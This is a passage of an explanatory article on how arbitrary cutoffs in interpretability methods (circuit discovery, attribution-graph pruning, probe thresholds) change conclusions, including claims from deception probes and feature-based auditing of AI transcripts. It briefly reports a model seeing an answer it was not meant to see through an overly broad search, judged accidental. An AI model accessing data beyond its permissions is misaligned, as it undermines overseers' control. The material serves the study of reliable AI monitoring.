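# How arbitrary cutoffs in interpretability pipelines shape safety conclusions

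## Where do cutoffs enter an interpretability analysis?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the computation inside them. Most of its methods produce a continuous score for a part of the network or for one of its responses. Researchers then apply a cutoff, any setting that turns such a score into a yes-or-no decision. Where they place the cutoff can change the headline result. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) rebuilt a deception detector from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and found that the released code set the cutoff differently from the method as described. Correcting this lowered the detector's recall, the share of deceptive responses it flags, from at least 96% to 73.2%.

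### What researchers measure inside a model

Developers design a neural network's training process, but the procedures the network uses to answer questions emerge from training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to recover these procedures. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In the concept-based approach, they start from a concept, such as lying, and look for something inside the network that corresponds to it.

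Current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer are its activations. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers, and every component reads from it and adds its output to it. An attention head is a component that carries information from one token to another, such as from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model must repeat it. An MLP block works on one token position at a time and contains thousands of simple units called neurons.

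All components add their outputs to the same sum, so each can affect any later component, including those several layers away. The connections between components, called edges, therefore far outnumber the components themselves. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour.

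To test whether a component matters, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on a different input. The third variant is the usual form of activation patching. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a sound classifier. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the first MLP block's activation with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed.

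Patching every component this way takes a separate run for each, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients:

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f(x)) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

Here M is some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, f(x) is the component's activation on the original input, and f(x̃) is its activation on the altered one. The first factor is M's sensitivity to small changes in the activation, and the second is the actual change. Their product is an attribution score, which assumes that M responds linearly to the activation. A common refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Nearly every component gets a nonzero score, so the ranking alone doesn't determine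 which components to include in the circuit.

Heads and neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), one attempt to address this, is a second network that converts an activation x into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from h. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the entries of h. Each entry is a feature, which researchers usually label by reading the texts on which it is most active.

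A probe is simpler. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive responses, and fit a classifier, usually a weighted sum, to separate them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations. A high score means that an activation resembles those from the deceptive examples, but it does not establish that the model uses the information.

### From scores to a claim

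In most analyses, researchers score candidates, aggregate the scores over examples, select some candidates, accept or reject the outcome, and state a claim. Some select before they aggregate, and the order affects the result.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected components for each prompt before aggregating across prompts. For each of six tasks, they scored the components of five models on 1,000 prompts and kept the top K per cent for each prompt (top-k selection), with K ranging from 1 to 30. A component entered the task's circuit if it appeared in at least a fraction P of the 1,000 per-prompt circuits, where P is called the sharing percentage. At P = 50%, a component that appeared in 499 of them would be excluded because the rule requires 500. The same threshold would exclude a component with a very large effect on only a few dozen prompts, which might have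 been kept if they had averaged the scores first and selected once.

The main alternative to top-k selection is a threshold on the score. In automated circuit discovery, which Cirillo and colleagues describe, an algorithm works backwards from the output, ablating each edge in turn and deleting it if the model's output distribution changes by less than a fixed amount τ. Because a threshold doesn't fix the circuit's size, it can fail by returning an empty circuit or nearly the whole model. Top-k selection fails when no component contributes much to the behaviour, because it still returns a circuit of the requested size.

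The next cutoff is for accepting a circuit as faithful, meaning that it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. For one of their circuit types, Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, set a loss budget, the amount of prediction error they tolerate after ablation. A larger budget allows a smaller circuit to pass.

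With sparse autoencoders, a setting chosen in training shapes which features later steps can score. The encoder sets every negative entry to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree, and the penalty weight λ controls how many stay on. Some designs instead fix the number of active features.

A probe flags a response when its score exceeds a detection threshold. Researchers usually set this threshold by choosing a tolerable false positive rate, the share of honest responses wrongly flagged, and finding the score that gives that rate on a sample of ordinary text. Cooney and colleagues calibrate their probes so that 1% of responses to everyday instructions exceed the threshold. The threshold therefore depends on which instructions are sampled, and a deployed model may receive quite different ones.

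Each of these settings acts on the output of the one before it. If a component narrowly misses the top 10% on 501 of 1,000 prompts, the selection rule drops it on those prompts, the sharing rule then drops it from the circuit, and the faithfulness test evaluates a circuit without it. The final claim doesn't reflect how narrowly the component missed the first cutoff.

### Comparing two circuits

Many conclusions rest on a comparison: the same circuit appears on new prompts, or two models share a mechanism. The standard measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets have in common divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose an analyst ranks components by attribution score on two sets of prompts ("head 5.2" is head 2 in layer 5):

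| Rank | Prompt set A | Prompt set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 0 | MLP 0 |
| 2 | MLP 4 | MLP 4 |
| 3 | head 5.2 | head 7.6 |
| 4 | head 3.1 | head 9.9 |
| 5 | head 7.6 | head 5.2 |

With the rankings fixed, keeping the top two components from each gives identical circuits, with a Jaccard overlap of 1. With the top four, the circuits share two of six distinct components, so the overlap falls to 0.33. With the top five, they share four of six, and the overlap rises to 0.67. Two circuits of equal size that share half their components have a Jaccard overlap of only a third, so the measure makes circuits look less similar than they are.

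The cutoff also changes how much overlap to expect by chance. If two analysts each picked a fraction q of the components at random, their expected overlap would be about q/(2 − q). That is 0.005 when they keep 1% and 0.18 when they keep 30%, so an overlap of 0.2 would be far above chance at the 1% cutoff but close to chance at 30%.

Ties between scores cause a less visible problem. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had most of its weights held at zero. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke them at random. A fixed rule can favour the same heads in both models and so create agreement that the scores do not support.

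### Choices that are not cutoffs

An analyst also chooses the type of ablation, the measure M, the altered inputs, the dataset and the attribution method. These choices determine the scores but don't turn them into decisions, and they can matter more than the cutoff does. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods with K and P held fixed, and changing the method altered the component-level circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks within one of the methods overlapped by 0.56.

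The effect of a cutoff also depends on other choices in the analysis. Mahale applied one acceptance rule, a threshold set relative to the evaluation metric, to circuits from GPT-2 small. The rule rejected 0.3% of cases under comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, and 77.9% under sufficiency, which measures what the circuit achieves alone. Readers can therefore learn little from a threshold value without knowing the metric. Multiverse analysis varies all such choices together, which addresses a broader question than a sweep over one cutoff.

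Changing the detection cutoff cannot correct wrong labels either. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. By that definition, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. If it does not, the examples labelled "deceptive" contain no lies.

### Five kinds of safety claim

The stakes of a cutoff depend on the sentence that someone eventually writes. Five kinds of sentence recur in safety work.

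A presence claim is a claim that something is there, such as that the model has a deception feature or that the feature was active in this conversation. For these claims, a lenient cutoff produces false alarms. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes sampling transcripts from training and flagging those in which a chosen feature's maximum activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Roughly one ordinary transcript in a hundred will reach that cutoff for any single feature. If an auditor watched fifty unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would reach it for at least one. Anthropic used the cutoff only to choose which transcripts to examine further. It then removed groups of transcripts in which the feature had activated for uninteresting reasons, such as fiction about the concept, and staff reviewed the most concerning groups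 by hand.

Claims of absence can't be checked in the same way, because "no hidden goal was found" leaves nothing to read. The error to worry about is missing something that is there. In an episode from the same system card, the model ran an overly broad database search and saw an answer it was not supposed to see. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and takes this as a sign that it was an accident. That may well be right, but the inference depends on what activation level counts as "active" and on which features are available. As Cirillo and colleagues observe, a sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to contain the concept an analyst is looking for. If training never produced a feature for that concept, lowering the activation cutoff will not reveal it.

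A cutoff can also mislead an analyst about where a behaviour is located, for example in the late layers. In Mahale's runs on GPT-2 small, the most common description placed the behaviour in early layers and was associated with large circuits, while the next most common placed it in late layers and was associated with small ones. An analyst who changed only the permitted circuit size could plausibly switch from one description to the other, although size accounts for only part of the disagreement. An engineer who relied on the wrong description would then monitor or edit the wrong layers.

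A specificity claim, such as that removing a component affects deception and nothing else, needs a comparison across tasks. Li and Subramani measured the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit and subtracted the average loss from ablating other tasks' circuits. Under their main attribution method, the difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 29.4 for circuits made of single neurons. A loose selection cutoff can hide specificity by including components that many tasks use. In one of their models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A loose cutoff for side effects causes the opposite error, because a researcher who tolerates too much damage to other tasks will call an intervention specific when it isn't.

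Finally, the detection threshold determines both a probe's recall and its false positive rate. "The probe catches 96% of deceptive responses" means little without the false positive rate, since a probe that flags everything catches 100%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. The typical error is to report recall at one threshold and the false positive rate at another, as with the miscalibrated deception probe.

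### What "arbitrary" means here

A cutoff is arbitrary if an analyst could have defended a different value equally well. Many of the settings above are arbitrary in this sense, including the top 10%, the sharing percentage of one half, and the 1% false positive rate. An arbitrary cutoff does not undermine a conclusion that holds across the plausible range of values.

Li and Subramani, for example, report most results at P = 50% because at stricter values neuron-level circuits share almost nothing across prompts, which leaves little to plot. Their central contrast does not depend on this choice. Heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts far more than single neurons do at every circuit size they tried, under both attribution methods, and they report that their conclusions also hold when they replace activations with averages instead of zeros. The contrast can therefore be cited on its own,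 but the exact percentages change a good deal, so anyone citing one needs to give K and P with it.

Sheng and Fu report a similar result for their loss budget. They ranked several training conditions by the size of the extracted circuit, once with each attention head's query and key parts merged and once with them separate (these parts determine which tokens the head attends to). The two rankings agreed at every budget they tested, so the choice of budget, though arbitrary, did not affect that claim.

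Some cutoffs are also based on more than convention. Cirillo and colleagues kept the top three of six layers in an image-reconstruction network because those three scored much higher than the rest. A wide gap in the scores is a reason to put the cutoff there, and moving the threshold within the gap doesn't change which layers are kept.

It is difficult to define which cutoffs are "plausible". An unreasonable setting can overturn almost any finding. For example, if an analyst keeps 100% of the components, every pair of circuits from the same model has a Jaccard overlap of 1, which nobody would take as evidence of a shared mechanism. The range must therefore consist of values that a competent analyst might have used for the same purpose. Mahale admits only settings that already appear in published implementations. This excludes unreasonable values, but it also carries over the field's existing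 habits.

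## How do cutoffs decide which components belong to a circuit?

Three selection rules recur in circuit research on language models. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) deletes every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each edge and keeps the k edges with the largest effects. Attribution-graph pruning keeps the most influential nodes and edges until they account for a set share of the total influence. Under each rule, the analyst has to choose a number that nothing in the model determines.

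### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers had previously found circuits by hand, patching one component after another, and ACDC automates that search. The analyst supplies prompts that elicit a behaviour, altered prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. Working backwards from the output, the algorithm ablates each edge in turn with the signal from the altered prompt and measures how far the output moves from the full model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

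D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, G is the full model and H is whatever remains of the graph at that moment.

A small τ doesn't guarantee that the circuit closely matches the full model. Because the comparison is with the current H, each deletion can add a loss of almost τ, and the rule doesn't limit the total. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five language models from the Pythia family with thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016. The circuits they used to choose those thresholds ended up 0.24 to 0.50 away from the full model, hundreds of times the permitted loss per edge.

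The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects which ones it keeps. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, because the other still supplies the information, and then keeps the second. Reversing the order would keep the other edge instead, at the same τ. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting and report one task on which it affected their results.

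Their best-known test case shows how the choice of τ affects which components ACDC finds. Given a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and Mary then hands a drink to someone, GPT-2 small fills in "John" as the recipient, a task called indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour by hand to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including "negative" heads that push against the right answer. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all from the hand-made list and together sufficient for the task, but none of them negative. At τ = 0.00398, it returned 443 of 32,923 edges, which included negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 and several heads that the earlier work had not documented. When Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, instead of by KL divergence, ACDC found no negative heads at any threshold.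 Someone using ACDC to check whether any part of the model holds this behaviour back could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the threshold and the metric.

The threshold mattered less on another task, in which a small model completed Python documentation. ACDC returned 34 edges at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. The larger circuit was much closer to the full model (a divergence of 0.33, compared with 1.2), but the smaller one already contained five of the heads from the manual analysis. Lowering the threshold added head 1.2, which was described in the manual analysis as supporting and non-essential.

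For two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered exactly the right circuit at any threshold τ above zero, provided that it replaced activations with zeros. Edges that such a program doesn't use presumably have no effect, so any positive threshold separates them from the rest, whereas the edges in trained language models don't separate this cleanly.

When Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with other algorithms, they swept the threshold τ and calculated the area under the curve that plots correctly recovered edges against wrongly included ones. ACDC scored 0.87 on indirect object identification, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the hand-made circuit. Sweeping the threshold is a fair way to compare algorithms, but a user still has to report one circuit, and the area doesn't determine which one. Conmy and colleagues warn that the algorithms are "very sensitive to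 hyperparameter and metric choice".

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits extracted from rare words also work on common ones, in a task where the model copies a word from earlier in the text. With no hand-made circuit to compare against, they tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, discarded any for which another threshold gave a circuit both smaller and closer to the full model, and picked one of the rest for each model. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but changed their measure of transfer between word types by at most 5.5 percentage points. Their conclusion about transfer can therefore be cited without the threshold τ, but τ needs to be reported with any count of a circuit's edges.

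### Ranking edges and keeping the top k

ACDC has to test edges one by one, which is slow on large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead applies the attribution-patching formula from the previous section to all of them at once. EAP-IG is its integrated-gradients form. In the notation of Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the score of one activation a on an edge is

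I(a) = [a(x₁) − a(x₀)] × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a dα

where x₀ is the altered input, x₁ is the original one, M is the output measure, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from x₀ to x₁. The analyst adds up these scores over all the activations on the edge, averages over prompts, sorts the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k. A clean-up step then removes edges that no longer connect to anything on one side, so the final circuit can be slightly smaller than k.

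The analyst averages an edge's effects across prompts before taking the absolute value. If an edge raises M by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average score is zero and it drops out at any reasonable k. An older head-ranking method that Conmy and colleagues used for comparison takes the absolute value first, so the same pattern of effects would score 1 and probably survive. Averaging first therefore measures a consistent push in one direction, while taking absolute values first measures any effect, regardless of direction.

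EAP also scores each edge with the rest of the model intact and never rechecks it after discarding the others, so it may keep an edge but drop the edges that feed it. Bayat Makou and colleagues prefer ACDC for this reason. On their copying task, in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The result may be specific to that task, since they note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

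A top-k rule ranks edges by score and keeps the first k, so an edge whose score hasn't changed can still drop out of the circuit if other edges overtake it. ACDC instead keeps or removes each edge according to that edge's own measured effect at the time of the test.

### Keeping a share of the influence

Circuits found by ACDC or EAP usually describe a task, whereas an attribution graph describes one answer to one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the version that Anthropic uses. They trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using sparse features, and rebuilt the computation on a given prompt from those features. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge's weight is how much one node directly contributes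 to another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers have to prune the graph before they can read it.

Pruning begins by computing a matrix A, whose entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s. To get these shares, the algorithm divides the absolute value of each edge weight by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into the same node. Each row therefore adds up to 1, unless its node has no inputs.

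A covers only direct contributions. Multiplying it by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is the influence matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because contributions only run forward through the network, so no path can be longer than the graph is deep. A node's influence is its entry in the rows of B that belong to the candidate next tokens, weighted by the probability of each token.

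The algorithm then keeps the most influential nodes, in descending order, until they account for a set share of the total influence, 80% by default. It scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share in A by the influence of the node it feeds, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues report that the default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

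Suppose, as a toy example, that the output receives +6 from feature X, −3 from feature Y and +1 from feature Z, and that X gets all its input from feature W. By absolute value, X, Y and Z have input shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and W inherits X's 0.6. The total influence of these four features is 1.6. W and X hold 75% of it, and adding Y would bring the share to 94%. At the default setting, the graph therefore shows only W and X, and omits Y even though Y supplies 30% of the output's direct input and works against the answer. Taking absolute values also means that when a feature promotes the answer along one path and suppresses it along another, the rule adds the two contributions together even if they cancel in the model.

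Ameisen and colleagues published results for four thresholds on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as error.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
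| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04. Removing the last 28, between the default and the strictest setting, lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Completeness falls faster as the graph shrinks, but there is no clear stopping point in these four rows, and where to stop depends on how much a person can read.

The 27-node graph omits about half of the nodes in the default graph and nearly nine-tenths of those in the largest one. More than two-fifths of the important nodes' input comes from sources the graph doesn't show. A reader also can't tell whether a missing feature was inactive on this prompt or was active but fell below the cutoff. The cutoff is most likely to remove minor parallel routes to the same answer, which may make the computation look more like a single chain than it is.

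Pruning can also remove concepts that the transcoder has split across several features. In another acronym example, three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand, but only after the pruning algorithm has scored each one alone. The algorithm can therefore entirely remove a concept spread over ten weak features while keeping one that has the same total influence in a single feature.

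Raising the share to 0.95 would restore many of these nodes. The graphs would still omit features whose suppression mattered, because by default they include only active features. They also would not show why the model attended to one word and not another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues write that their "choice of thresholds is arbitrary" when pruning graphs. They set the thresholds by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs manageable. They defend this by arguing that a graph only supplies hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the original model. For example, to test the graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", they suppressed the features for each word and checked that the features for that word's initial weakened. They point out that when attention patterns are frozen, a direct effect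 of one feature on the next is nearly certain to appear, so the informative part of the test is whether the expected effects also appear further downstream.

In a broader check on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared its actual effect on later features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs of features had low influence but a large effect, which suggests that pruning by influence seldom discards a strong connection. Interventions are still better at catching features wrongly included than features wrongly left out, because a researcher working from the 27-node graph has no reason to test a feature that isn't in it.

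### How much the chosen circuits vary

All the comparisons so far change the cutoff and keep the prompts the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) also changed the prompts while keeping the selection rule the same, and found that the circuit can still change.

They first studied single edges, ablating each one in GPT-2 small on each prompt to measure its exact effect. Across prompts from the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. Estimates from EAP, a fast approximation, varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. So an edge's importance varies considerably with the prompt, and EAP adds further noise. The exact measurements cover only two tasks in one small model because they require so much compute.

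They then reran the whole discovery procedure on altered datasets. For bootstrap resampling, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with replacement, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also reworded the prompts and, separately, drew new datasets from the same broad family. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap resampling, 0.799 for reworded prompts and 0.790 for new datasets. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.561 means that about 28% of the edges in one are missing from the other, compared with about 11% at an overlap of 0.8.

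The averages hide large differences between models and tasks. In the table below, circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. In the "Greater-Than" task, the model must produce a year later than the one in the prompt, and in the "agreement" task, it must produce a verb that matches a singular or plural noun.

| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, paraphrase | Circuit error, bootstrap |
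|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | not run | 0.80 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | not run | 0.75 |
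| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | not run | 0.08 |

Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which were too simple to reword. In the five rows that have both figures, overlap averages 0.43 for bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrase, a wider gap than the one in the headline numbers. They interpret the gap to mean that the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording, while individual edges fluctuate with the sample. Sample size may also contribute, since a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times.

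The more stable circuits here are not consistently the more accurate ones. The Llama circuits for the agreement task are among the more stable, but they do not match the full model's output on at least three-quarters of inputs. The Greater-Than circuits are much less stable but much more accurate. The unstable Llama circuits for indirect objects are also inaccurate, so it is hard to say what their instability implies about the model's real mechanism.

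Only GPT-2 small on the agreement task was perfectly stable, with every resampled dataset producing the same circuit. This result should be treated with some caution because the published results also list a KL divergence of exactly zero for these circuits, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 8%.

Changing the method had larger effects than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven variants of EAP on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. On the Greater-Than task, the overlap was 0.086 for a variant that aggregated scores by median instead of sum and replaced activations with values from an altered prompt instead of an average. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071.

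These circuits are so small that the overlaps are less precise than they look. The 0.071 comes from circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge, and a second shared edge would have doubled it. The 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 0.36. On the agreement task, the same variations gave overlaps between 0.53 and 0.96. Changing how much noise was added to the prompts also changed the circuits in GPT-2 small.

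An experiment that varied many settings at once gave a more reassuring result. It produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. If each circuit had consisted of ten randomly chosen edges, together they would have used about 3,100. The different settings therefore select edges from much the same small part of the network, but the circuits vary much more in which of those edges they include. Only four edges appear in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appears in 91.5%. These data are good evidence that the behaviour depends on a small part of the network, but a claim that a particular edge belongs to the circuit usually needs to specify the settings used.

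### Why a hard cutoff amplifies noise

Averaging over many prompts removes most of the variation in a strong edge's score, but edges near the cutoff can still change order from one sample of prompts to the next. Suppose the last edge inside a circuit has a true average score of 1.00, the first edge outside has 0.98, and each score's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean. EAP scores often vary more than this. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.14, seven times the true difference. If the errors are independent, a fresh sample will put the edges in the wrong order about 44% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, that falls to about 8%.

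A swap between these edges hardly affects any quantity that depends on the scores, because 1.00 and 0.98 are nearly the same. But the circuit records only whether each edge is included, so the swap removes one edge and adds the other. The Jaccard overlap counts both changes as heavily as it would for the strongest edges in the model. Two circuits of 20 edges that differ by three such swaps have an overlap of 0.74.

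The problem grows with the number of edges that score close to the cutoff. If the cutoff falls in a wide gap between scores, as it did for the three layers that Cirillo and colleagues kept, small errors in the scores don't change the selection. Where scores are crowded, hundreds of edges may be within sampling error of the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally and that a weighted one might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. The handful of edges that recur in most of the 330 circuits is some evidence for such a core.

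ACDC can amplify noise further, since each decision changes the graph on which it makes the next one. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe small differences in the input changing which edge is removed when any one of several could be, after which the circuits diverge. They suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only edges that appear in most runs. That introduces another cutoff, the number of runs in which an edge must appear. Methods such as CIRCUS and Certified Circuits are designed to derive this cutoff, so that researchers don't have to pick it.

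### Does instability mean there is no single mechanism?

Méloux and colleagues measured instability, but they do not conclude that the model has no unique circuit for the task. They distinguish instability from non-identifiability, which would mean that even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. A model with exactly one mechanism would still yield varying circuits if some of its edges scored close to the cutoff and the sample of prompts was small. In that case, more data would identify the circuit. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes cluster around two or more values. Several distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but a few borderline edges could too.

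The inference fails in the other direction too. If a model has two equally good circuits, an algorithm that always tests edges in the same order may return the same one every time, and the perfect stability would then be a result of that fixed order.

Testing what the circuits do is more informative than comparing their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five models, using words of different frequency and running each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure between frequencies and between runs. Yet circuits extracted with words of one frequency also worked on words of other frequencies, and in the four larger models a core of edges shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. They conclude that the differing circuits carry out the same computation and that the extraction algorithm samples from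 a set of interchangeable circuits.

To check whether such tests would miss a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components in six of the models, and the same tests detected the difference in all six. Their negative result is therefore fairly convincing for copying, though it doesn't rule out differences between individual token positions or between features inside a component.

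### Where the variation comes from, and what reduces it

Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the scoring formula, where it can be fixed. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as though the activation moved at a steady rate between the two inputs. Often it doesn't. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), divides the path into K steps and weights the gradient at each step by the change that actually occurs there:

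Σₖ (∂M/∂a at step k) × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

This can change a ranking, as a small example shows. The output is the sum of two branches, y₁² and 0.8 × y₂, where y₁ = α² and y₂ = α as α goes from 0 to 1. The first branch changes the output by 1 and the second by 0.8. EAP-IG scores the first branch 1 × ∫2α² dα = 0.67 and the second 0.8, so a rule that keeps only the top branch keeps the second, even though the first has the larger effect. Conductance scores them 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is such a sum, and that integrated gradients can fail to. Real networks combine branches in more complicated ways, so ranking them correctly in this case is a minimum requirement for a method and doesn't guarantee correct rankings in a whole model.

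CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits from different sets overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. This supports the view that some of the instability is estimation error. The boundary problem remains, because CEAP still ends by keeping a fixed number of edges.

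Rephrasing is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in different templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. If the model uses different edges for different templates, the mix of templates in the dataset partly determines which edges pass the cutoff. An edge with an effect of 1 on one template and 0 on all others gets an average score equal to that template's share of the prompts. At a threshold of 0.4, the edge is included when the share is 50% and excluded when it is 30%. Neither result would be an estimation error.

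This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase that Méloux and colleagues found, though Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. The two findings may be compatible, because datasets that each mix several wordings can have similar averages even if the circuits for individual wordings differ. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the agreement task, which is where Wu and colleagues found the two groups.

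It is less clear how far the template result generalizes. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it "impossible" to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, while the full paper says this "may be an unattainable goal". The more cautious wording better fits the evidence, which comes from two small models and three tasks. Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model with most of its weights at zero would merge the circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but for one of the coding tasks, the overlap between different tasks rose by a similar amount. The model may therefore have been reusing its few remaining parts for everything.

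A third kind of variation, which they consider mostly harmless, is that a circuit can look faithful on average but score very badly on individual prompts. On one prompt, the error was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges. The error measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect on the same prompt, so it becomes very large when the model barely distinguishes the two answers. Without that division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on such prompts. A per-prompt error limit would therefore reject circuits mainly where the model had little behaviour to explain.

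## When does a component count as shared across prompts or tasks?

Circuit discovery often returns different circuits for different prompts, even within one task. To describe how a model performs the task in general, researchers need a rule for combining these circuits, which introduces another cutoff. They also need to compare the result with the circuits for other tasks, because a component that recurs on every prompt may be one the model uses for every task.

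### Combining circuits from many prompts

In Li and Subramani's method, each prompt i has its own circuit Cᵢ, the top K per cent of components. The common circuit at sharing percentage P is then

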